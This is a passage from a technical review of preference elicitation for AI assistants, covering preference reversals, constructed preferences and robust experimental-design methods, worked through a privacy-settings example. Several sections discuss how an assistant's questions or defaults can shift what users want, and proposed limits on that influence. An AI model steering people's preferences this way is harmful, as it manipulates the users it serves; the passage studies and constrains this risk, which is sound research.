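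The researchers also tested whether players asked high prices for risky bets because they wanted to play them. They included bets that lost money on average and had people name the most they would pay to avoid playing. The reversals went the other way, as the explanation predicts. People who had chosen the bet with the large possible loss often paid more to avoid it than to avoid the other bet. A taste for risky bets would have led them to pay less.

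In 1972, the researchers still said such habits did an injustice to a person's "underlying system of values". By 1995, in *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic summarised two decades of research with the view that preferences are "often constructed—not merely revealed" when someone asks for them. The reversals fit either description. People may have a preference that one of the methods distorts, or they may work out an answer each time from whatever the question brings to mind.

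### What a nuisance parameter can represent

A question can distort how a person reports a preference, change the preference, or ask for one the person hasn't formed yet. It can be impossible to tell from a single answer which of these happened. Suppose three users of the settings assistant each leave "privacy" ticked with probability 0.95. A week later, each sees a plain screen.

| What happened at the ticked screen | Leaves "privacy" ticked | Chooses "privacy" a week later |
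|---|---|---|
| User values convenience but accepted the default | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| User valued convenience but came to value privacy | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| User had no settled preference and still has none | 0.95 | 0.50 |

A nuisance parameter ψ suits the first user, whose preference θ stays fixed while a habit affects the answer. It also suits the wording experiment, where the participants' values came from the scoring rules and did not change. A designer could let ψ represent whether someone judges paths by partial return or regret. The learner would still need questions whose answers separate ψ from θ, and correct probabilities for how people answer.

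For the second user, θ has changed, so the learner's model must let θ vary over time and specify how each question affects it. The parameter ψ could describe how easily this person is influenced, but that isn't enough if the model still treats θ as fixed. Progress towards the truth also becomes ambiguous, because the mathematics doesn't determine whether the true preference is the one the user had before the question or the one they had afterwards. The answer "privacy" on the ticked screen counts as a loss under the first definition and a gain under the second.

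*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people, after choosing between options, came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happened most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, which is also when a learner has most reason to ask.

Suppose the third user has no settled preference and answers each plain screen as if tossing a coin. Under the earlier stopping rule, the assistant stops as soon as one answer is two ahead of the other, so it always ends up 98.8% sure of a preference the user doesn't have. This takes four screens on average, compared with 2.4 for a user who does have a preference, so the error is hard to detect from the interview's length.

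The designer can reduce this problem by adding "undecided" as a third possible value of θ. If its initial probability is 0.10, two conflicting answers raise it to 0.24, and two matching answers lower it to 0.06. But whether the person is undecided then becomes part of what the questions are meant to find out, rather than a nuisance variable.

Even that may not be enough, because people who construct a preference may not answer at random. The casino players were fairly predictable once you knew whether they were choosing or pricing. A learner could assume that choices are accurate and use ψ for the habit of overweighting the prize when setting a price. Or it could assume that prices are accurate and use ψ for a habit that distorts choices. Both models could fit the answers, but they would lead the learner to recommend different bets to the same person.

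### What should elicitation aim at?

Many researchers respond to such findings by looking for a better model of how people answer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses several ways to do this. A designer can include known biases in the model, but will miss any that psychologists haven't discovered. The learner can instead try to infer people's biases along with their preferences, but then it needs some limit on what a bias can be.

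In the settings example, a user who values privacy and picks what they value with probability 0.9 gives the same answers on plain screens as a user who values convenience and picks what they value with probability 0.1. The answers don't rule out the second description, though we would dismiss it as absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that telling the learner to prefer simpler explanations doesn't reliably solve this problem.

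Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour the assumption of resource rationality, that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Someone who leaves a box ticked may be saving effort on a choice that seems unimportant. The learner then has reason to expect some mistakes more than others, and to rely more on decisions that people have thought about for longer. The assumption also rules out people who consistently choose the opposite of what they want. But the learner can't use it to decide which preference to serve when someone's preferences change.

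For this reason, among others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant with a broad role shouldn't treat a person's preferences as its target. Changes are easy to deal with when a person merely learns new facts, because the assistant can aim for what they would want if they were better informed. But people also change by drifting into new habits, by deliberately taking up a new way of life, or by adapting to bad circumstances. In these cases, the later preference may not be better informed than the earlier one in any sense.

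They propose that an assistant should instead meet standards for a good assistant, which society would have to agree on. A good assistant doesn't pretend to be certain about what someone wants. If a choice is hard because the options are good in different ways, the assistant helps the person make an informed decision instead of deciding for them. In the settings example, this would be a reason for the device to ask an undecided user for permission every time, even if the assistant's calculation favoured one of the fixed settings.

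Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept ordinary preference learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another. They also point out that people who rate a language model's answers often judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than which one they personally prefer. Such ratings are already evidence about a standard. But people have to agree on the standard, and a good assistant still has to find out what each user is trying to do.

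Kanwal and Tran keep preferences in the model but let them change. In their framework, a person's values and beliefs at the next step depend on their current ones, on what the AI system does, and on how it presents information or asks questions. Asking is "itself an intervention in preference formation", so a designer has to consider how a question affects the person as well as what it reveals.

They would let the system pursue the person's well-being only within limits on how it changes the person:

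- It shouldn't set someone's immediate wants against their longer-term commitments and values.
- The person should still approve of what happened when they look back on it.
- The system shouldn't shift preferences too far or too fast, compared with some baseline.
- It shouldn't make factual errors behind the person's preferences worse.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

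Suppose the ticked screen led one in ten of the users who value convenience to value privacy instead. Compared with the plain screen, the tick would raise the proportion who value privacy by five percentage points, from 50% to 55%. Those users might well approve afterwards, because they would be judging by their new preference. Their approval therefore can't be the only test, and much of the protection has to come from the separate limit on influence.

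Kanwal and Tran leave open how large a shift is acceptable, how to measure it, and what the baseline should be, and they report no experiments. They explain why a simpler rule, which Carroll and colleagues had considered, would not be enough. That rule allows only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every preference the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, but often few other actions would.

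The two sides of this dispute need each other. A better model of how people answer can separate a habit from a preference, but it can't determine whether an earlier or a later preference should count. A limit on the system's influence settles part of that question, but applying it requires estimating what the person would have wanted if the system had asked differently. The system has to infer this from what people do and say, including their answers to questions that may have changed what they want.

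## What can make question choice safer?

A designer can limit the damage from a learner's wrong assumptions without knowing exactly which ones are wrong. One way is to alternate between ETIG and ELIG, so that the learner devotes some of its questions to habits. Other methods change how the learner scores a question, how much an answer changes its beliefs, which questions it favours, or how much it relies on answers from an earlier task. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on simulated data, and no test used real people's preferences.

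### Planning for a mistaken prior

Two questions can look equally good under one prior but not under a slightly different one. In *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, Go and Isaac (2022) imagine a doctor who thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having some condition and can order one of two blood tests. Test A almost never misses the condition but gives a false alarm for half of healthy people. Test B is wrong 18.4% of the time, whether or not the patient has the condition. Both have an expected information gain of 0.22 nats. If the chance were really 40%, the expected gain would be 0.195 nats for test A and 0.208 for test B. If it were 60%, the expected gain would be 0.223 nats for test A and 0.208 for test B. A cautious doctor would order test B because its lowest expected gain across these cases is higher.

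Go and Isaac's robust expected information gain (REIG) applies this reasoning to any set of questions. The designer sets a limit, ε, and REIG scores each question using the least favourable prior whose divergence from the learner's own prior is at most ε. A limit of 0.1 nats, for example, lets a 50:50 prior shift to about 72:28.

Let G(θ) be the average gain from people with preference θ, which is the divergence of their expected answers from the learner's overall prediction. Ordinary expected information gain is the average of G(θ) over the learner's prior. The robust score averages it over the least favourable prior, q:

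REIG(x) = min over q of Σ q(θ) G(θ), where D(q ‖ p) ≤ ε

This overestimates the true worst-case gain by at most ε, because it uses the learner's original prediction of the answers. It is the average gain of a learner that keeps its old prior while questioning people whose preferences follow q.

The learner doesn't have to search through all the possible priors. A standard result in optimisation reduces the problem to finding a single number, λ:

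REIG(x) = −min over λ > 0 of [ λε + λ ln( average over θ of exp(−G(θ)/λ) ) ]

The program draws preferences from the prior and estimates G(θ) for each, as it would for the ordinary score. It then finds the best λ, which adds very little computation. The score equals the ordinary information gain when the budget is zero and falls towards the smallest G(θ) as the budget grows.

The table shows the result for the ticked screen in the settings example. The middle column follows Go and Isaac, who allow the prior for the preference to be wrong but trust the learner's model of how people answer. The last column extends this by allowing the proportions of all four kinds of user to be wrong.

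| Budget (nats) | Doubt about preferences only | Doubt about preferences and habits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| 0.1 | 0.285 | 0.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.280 | −0.033 |

Doubting only the preferences makes almost no difference, because the score never falls below 0.275 nats, however large the budget. That is the average gain from users who value convenience, but the real gain from a default-taker who values convenience is −0.997 nats.

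The danger does appear in the last column, where the budget is 0.3 nats. That budget allows for a population in which 29% of users, instead of 5%, are default-takers who value convenience, and in that population the ticked screen would do harm on average. The assistant would then prefer the control question, which scores zero. If it could show the plain screen, it would prefer that to both, because the plain screen scores 0.368 at every budget. But the assistant would choose the control question only because it is harmless. As Sloman and colleagues note, the robust score doesn't reward a question for providing information about nuisance parameters.

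Go and Isaac also give a formula that allows for doubt about the answers themselves, but they didn't test it. They tested the simpler score on the simulated preference problem from *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, in which the learner looks for a person's point of indifference. They set the budget to the divergence they measured between two priors, 0.2 nats. The robust score stayed below the ordinary information gain under both priors, as it should, and was highest for a different question. But a learner facing a real person has no second prior to measure against, and Go and Isaac doubt that anyone can usually set the budget in advance.

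They suggest basing the budget on the error in the learner's estimates of the scores, because the robust score also lowers estimates that are too high. When they estimated scores from only a few random draws in a simulated comparison of two groups, a budget of 0.1 nats corrected the worst overestimates. In the preference problem, the same budget lowered some estimates below the true value, and with one estimation method it changed which question ranked first.

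### An opponent with a budget

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* treats the choice of question as a game, to allow for errors in both the prior and the answer model. The learner picks a rule for choosing questions. An imaginary opponent, called nature, knows the rule and chooses the true distribution of preferences and answers to make the answers as uninformative as possible.

Without a limit, the opponent could make everyone's answers independent of their preferences. No question would then reveal anything about those preferences, and the learner would have no reason to choose one question over another. The paper therefore restricts the opponent to distributions whose divergence from the learner's model, averaged over the questions the learner might ask, is at most a budget ρ.

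The solution is a score called Sibson's α-mutual information. For a question about a preference, it is

score(x) = α/(α − 1) × ln Σ ( Σ p(θ) p(y | x, θ)^α )^(1/α)

The inner sum is over preferences and the outer sum is over answers. α lies between 0 and 1, and is smaller when the opponent has a larger budget. The score approaches ordinary expected information gain as α approaches 1, and approaches zero for every question as α approaches 0.

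With α at 0.5, the plain screen scores 0.223 nats, the ticked screen 0.170 and the control question zero. ETIG gives the same order, and no value of α would lead the assistant to ask the control question.

When α is close to 1, the score is roughly the expected information gain minus (1 − α)/2 times the variance of the gain. This penalty can fail to protect against questions that help most people and mislead a few, because the learner calculates the variance from its own model. In the assistant's model, misled users are rare, and the variance is slightly lower for the ticked screen (0.39) than for the plain one (0.43), so the screen that does harm gets a slightly smaller penalty.

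The score also can't be negative, because the game assumes that the learner finds the right posterior for whatever distribution the opponent has chosen. A low score therefore warns that a question may be uninformative, but no score warns that it may mislead. Protection against misleading answers has to come from the other half of the solution, which is a more cautious update. The learner raises the probability of the answer to the power α before it applies Bayes' rule:

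p(θ | y, x) ∝ p(θ) p(y | x, θ)^α

(The symbol ∝ means that the learner rescales the results to add up to one.)

The paper tests both halves in two simulations. In the first simulation, the learner fitted a straight line and assumed normally distributed errors, but the real errors included more extreme values. In the second, it compared the success rates of two options, and the results varied more than its model assumed. Ordinary updating made the learner badly overconfident in both simulations, and lowering α reduced the overconfidence.

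| Simulation | How the learner chose | Typical error, ordinary (α = 1) | Typical error, cautious (α = 0.115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | At random | 0.682 | 0.478 |
| Straight line | By score | 0.257 | 0.250 |
| Two success rates | At random | 0.109 | 0.090 |
| Two success rates | By score | 0.106 | 0.071 |

In the straight-line problem, choosing questions well mattered far more than updating cautiously. In the other problem, choosing questions by information gain alone hardly helped, but choosing and updating cautiously together reduced the error by about a third.

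Neither problem involved preferences or people. The paper describes α as a subjective choice, like the prior, that reflects how much the designer trusts the model. The researchers could compare several values of α in simulations because they knew the truth. The paper also acknowledges that planning for the worst case can make a learner too cautious, and it does not settle how to adjust α as answers come in.

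### Giving answers less weight

With the cautious update at half weight (α = 0.5), the answer "privacy" on the ticked screen lowers the probability that the user values convenience to 0.31 instead of 0.17. The table shows the effect on r*, in nats.

| Kind of user | Full weight | Half weight |
|---|---|---|
| Values privacy, attentive | 0.300 | 0.221 |
| Values privacy, default-taker | 0.403 | 0.270 |
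| Values convenience, attentive | 0.417 | 0.312 |
| Values convenience, default-taker | −0.997 | −0.430 |
| Average | 0.293 | 0.232 |

The harm falls by more than half, and the average gain by about a fifth. Every user loses some of the gain, even on a question that needs no protection. On the plain screen, r* falls from 0.368 to 0.296 nats for all four kinds of user. The protection also weakens over repeated answers if the assistant discounts each one separately, because two misleading answers at half weight do as much damage as one at full weight.

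It would be better to discount only the suspicious answers. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, try this by replacing the probability of the answer with a loss, a number ℓ that measures how badly a possible value of θ fits the answer:

p(θ | y, x) ∝ p(θ) exp(−ω ℓ(θ, x, y))

The learning rate ω controls how much influence the data have. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the answer's probability and ω is 1, this is Bayes' rule. With the same loss and a smaller ω, it is the cautious update above. Other losses treat answers unequally. The one that Barlas and colleagues mainly use gives each answer a weight proportional to

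1 / √(1 + (y − γ)²/c²)

where γ is the answer the learner expects and c controls how quickly the weight falls. An answer at a distance of 3c from the expected one gets about a third of the maximum weight. An earlier method set c by the learner's uncertainty about the next answer. With little data, that uncertainty can shrink before the learner has a good idea of what to expect, so it dismisses perfectly good answers. Barlas and colleagues instead lower c on a fixed schedule.

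The score for questions changes to match. The new score, the Gibbs expected information gain, still averages how far each possible answer would move the learner's beliefs, but it gives the most weight to the answers the learner would trust most, which aren't necessarily the ones it considers most likely.

Barlas and colleagues simulated four kinds of experiment, each with a correct model, with outliers in the data, and with the wrong kind of noise. In one, the learner could take five measurements of how a drug moves through the body, and in the outlier version half of them could be corrupted. The new method predicted worse than the ordinary one when the model was correct, because it learned more slowly, but it usually predicted better when the model was wrong. It also beat a learner that used the robust update but chose its measurements by ordinary information gain, so changing how measurements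 were chosen helped too.

The learning rate had to suit the loss. In the same drug experiment, when the model was wrong, a learner that gave all data a fifth of their normal weight did worse as it collected more data. Barlas and colleagues suspect this weight was too low for that loss. They have no rule for choosing the learning rate before any data arrive.

In another of the four experiments, a simulated agent chose between two baskets of goods ten times, and the learner had to infer its preferences. Barlas and colleagues couldn't use the loss that discounts outliers, because it requires a smooth formula for the probability of an answer. They could only discount every choice equally, to 0.6 of its normal weight. The learner's error was low in all three versions, but none was tested on choices made by people.

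An outlier detector would probably miss answers given by accepting a default. When someone leaves "privacy" ticked because it was the default, the answer doesn't look unusual, because the assistant had given it a probability of 0.545. The less common answer, "convenience", is more reliable.

### Choosing data for a model that is wrong

When no value of θ or ψ describes how people answer, a learner's errors depend on where it has collected its data. Tang and colleagues break down these errors for a learner that has to predict a number. Let t be the true value in some future case, b the prediction of the best version of the learner's model, and m the prediction the learner makes. Then, averaging over future cases,

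average (m − t)² = average (b − t)² + average (m − b)² + 2 × average (b − t)(m − b)

The first term on the right is the error built into the model, which no data can remove. The second is the error from limited data. The third depends on whether these two errors are in the same direction. Suppose the true value is 10 and the best version of the model predicts 12. If the learner predicts 13, its squared error is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. If it predicts 11, it is equally far from the best version, but its squared error is only 4 + 1 − 4 = 1. Tang and colleagues say that the third term amplifies the error in the first case and reduces it in the second.

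The same product, (b − t)(m − b), can guide the choice of questions, but for this purpose a large positive value is a good sign. It means that the two errors reinforce each other, and collecting data there tends to reduce the part of the error that data can reduce. Tang and colleagues therefore call such a question de-amplifying.

Their upper limit on the error also grows as the data become less representative. One factor in it is the largest ratio of a case's later frequency to its frequency in training. If one kind of choice makes up 30% of someone's later decisions but only 3% of the interview, that factor is at least 10.

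They propose two scores. The first, R-I, stands for representative and informative:

R-I(x) = EIG(x) × (1 − λ M₁/M₀)

M₀ measures how much the questions asked so far differ from future cases, M₁ measures the same thing after adding question x, and λ sets how much this matters. The second score, R-IDeA, multiplies R-I by another factor:

R-IDeA(x) = R-I(x) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(|m(x) − g(x)| − τ)/κ))

Because b is unknown, the learner trains a second model, g, to stand in for b. Training rewards g for fitting the existing data while differing from the learner's predictions. The factor is close to 1 where g and the learner differ by much more than the threshold τ, and κ controls how sharply the factor changes.

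The argument for this factor is incomplete. The size of a disagreement doesn't show its direction, so it can't by itself show whether two errors add up or cancel. Tang and colleagues give a theorem that a large enough gap between m and b guarantees that the errors add up, but this can't hold without a further condition. For example, if the truth is 0, the best version of the model predicts 1, and the learner predicts −9, the gap is 10 and the errors partly cancel.

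The score nevertheless did well in their three simulated problems. In the first, the learner fitted a straight line to data from a curve. R-I had lower errors than both random choice and ordinary information gain, and R-IDeA had the lowest. Replacing g with the true b made little difference. R-IDeA also had the lowest errors in the other two problems, which were finding the source of a signal and measuring how the body processes a drug. Its data there were the least representative of any method's, so representativeness can't explain its success in those two problems.

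Barlas and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, later ran R-IDeA in their own drug simulations. When the data had outliers or the model assumed the wrong noise, R-IDeA's errors were so much larger than the other methods' that they left it off the chart. Together, the two papers suggest that R-IDeA's success depends on how the model is wrong. Their results don't contradict each other, because they measure error differently and test different kinds of wrong model. R-IDeA also has three settings that the designer has to choose, and changing one affects how the others work.

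None of these tests involved people, and the method's aim, predicting future observations, only partly fits preference elicitation. A learner can predict someone's answers well while being wrong about what they value. If a default-taker who values convenience leaves the box ticked on one screen, the assistant's probability that they will leave the next one ticked rises from 0.545 to 0.84. That is closer to the true figure of 0.95, but the assistant's beliefs about what they value become less accurate. If the user's future decisions all come with a ticked box, the ticked screen is also the most representative question the assistant could ask.

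### Reusing answers from another task

An assistant often has answers from an earlier device or project, but using them risks negative transfer because the person's preference θ carries over, while the circumstances ψ may not. In their paper on transfer learning with unknown sources, Sloman and colleagues propose PROMPT, a three-step method for a learner that doesn't know which circumstances produced which old answers.

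First, the learner uses indirect evidence, z, to estimate the circumstances of the new task:

p(ψ | z) ∝ p(ψ) p(z | ψ)

This proxy might be an expert's opinion of how good the care is at a new patient's hospital. In the settings example, it could be the answer to the control question.

Second, the learner gives each old answer a relevance, R, which depends on how well it would fit the new circumstances. Ideally, this would be the probability of the answer for someone with the true preference in the new circumstances. The learner doesn't know the true preference, so one option is to average over its prior:

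Rᵢ(ψ) = average over θ of p(yᵢ | θ, ψ)

It can then refine the weights by calculating a posterior for θ, averaging over the posterior instead of the prior, and repeating these steps a few times.

Third, it combines everything into one posterior, treating each old answer as if it came from the new task but raising its probability to the power of its relevance:

p(θ, ψ | y, z) ∝ p(θ, ψ) × p(z | ψ) × product over i of p(yᵢ | θ, ψ)^Rᵢ(ψ)

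An old answer with a relevance of zero has no effect. The learner no longer needs a prior for the circumstances of the old tasks, which could cause negative transfer if it were wrong, but it does need a good relevance function.

PROMPT also assumes that the proxy doesn't depend on θ. The control question about duplicate notifications meets this condition, but "How carefully do you read privacy settings?" would not, because someone who values privacy probably reads them more carefully. The reply would be evidence about both the preference and habits, but the first step would count it only as evidence about habits.

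Sloman and colleagues first tested PROMPT on simulated medical treatments. Each outcome was the sum of a treatment effect, which was the same everywhere, and an effect of local care, which varied. The proxy was a simulated expert who rated from 0 to 7 how typical an outcome would be of the new setting. When treatment and quality of care varied independently, PROMPT did about as well as ordinary Bayesian updating. When they varied together, which made their effects hard to separate, PROMPT usually did better, especially if many old cases resembled the new one. It kept this advantage when the researchers corrupted some of the ratings. In a second simulation, which used curves instead of straight lines, it usually did at least as well as ordinary updating.

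Sloman and colleagues also tested PROMPT on real data from 24 studies of people trying to stop smoking. Each study compared some of four treatments, and the researchers predicted each study's results from the other 23. The proxies were again artificial. PROMPT predicted better than ordinary updating in most of the 24 cases but much worse in some, and the researchers don't yet know why. Its advantage shrank as the proxies became more precise, because ordinary updating made better use of them. The data recorded whether people stopped smoking, not what they preferred. The true treatment effects were unknown, so the researchers could check PROMPT's predictions but not whether it had moved closer to the truth.

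The theory behind the method shows that, if the proxy is informative enough, the risk of negative transfer depends on how good the relevance function is, not on how precise the proxy is. In the settings example, calculating relevance from the answers alone can make things worse. Suppose a user who values convenience saw three screens on an old phone, each with "privacy" already ticked. They hurried through the first two and left "privacy" ticked, then read the third and chose "convenience". On the new device they are reading carefully, and a proxy has made the assistant certain that they are.

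Attentive users as a group choose "privacy" and "convenience" equally often, so each old answer starts with a relevance of 0.5. This raises the assistant's probability that the user values privacy to 0.75. "Privacy" now fits the assistant's beliefs better than "convenience", so when it updates the relevances, the two hurried "privacy" answers rise to 0.7 and the careful "convenience" answer falls to 0.3. The probability that the user values privacy is then 0.92, and after two more rounds it is 0.97. An assistant that assumed one answer in ten came from someone who takes the default would have ended at 0.74.

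The relevance function fails here because it gives the most weight to the majority answer, which was the misleading one. If the assistant had recorded how long the user spent on each screen, it could have given the hurried answers a relevance of 0 and the careful one a relevance of 1. It would then have been 90% sure that the user valued convenience.

### Checking for harm before the interview

Before the learner asks any questions, a designer can draw imaginary people from the learner's prior and count how many a question would mislead. This requires no data and no knowledge of anyone's true preference. In their 2023 draft, Sloman and colleagues drew 10,000 people for each of two models and found that the question with the highest ETIG would mislead about 25% of them in the preference model and about 45% in a linear model with a hidden variable.

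This count was a poor guide to when to switch questions during an interview, but it is more useful for comparing questions beforehand. In the settings example, the ticked screen would mislead 5% of the assistant's imaginary users and the plain screen would mislead none, so a designer who can offer either should choose the plain one. The designer can also compare the sizes of the losses and check whether another question would have been safe for the same people.

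The people in this test come from the learner's prior, so the test can't detect a danger that the prior leaves out. If 40% of real users accept defaults, split evenly between the two preferences, the ticked screen misleads 20% of all users, but an assistant that assumes only 10% accept defaults will estimate 5%. A learner whose model has no nuisance parameters will always estimate zero, so its questions can look safe just because the designer left people's habits out of the model.

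Even the plain screen's perfect result depends on this. Suppose the screen lists privacy first, and some users pick the first option 95% of the time without reading further, but the assistant's prior doesn't include such users. For one who values convenience, r* on the plain screen is −1.50 nats, which is worse than any result for a default-taker on the ticked screen.

A designer can partly fix this by drawing the imaginary people from a wider range than the learner's prior covers, while still calculating the updates with that prior. For example, adding a few users who always pick the first option would expose the problem with the plain screen. But the designer has to think of this habit first or find it in records of real interviews. Those records would reveal it only if they included evidence of what people valued besides their answers to the same kind of question.
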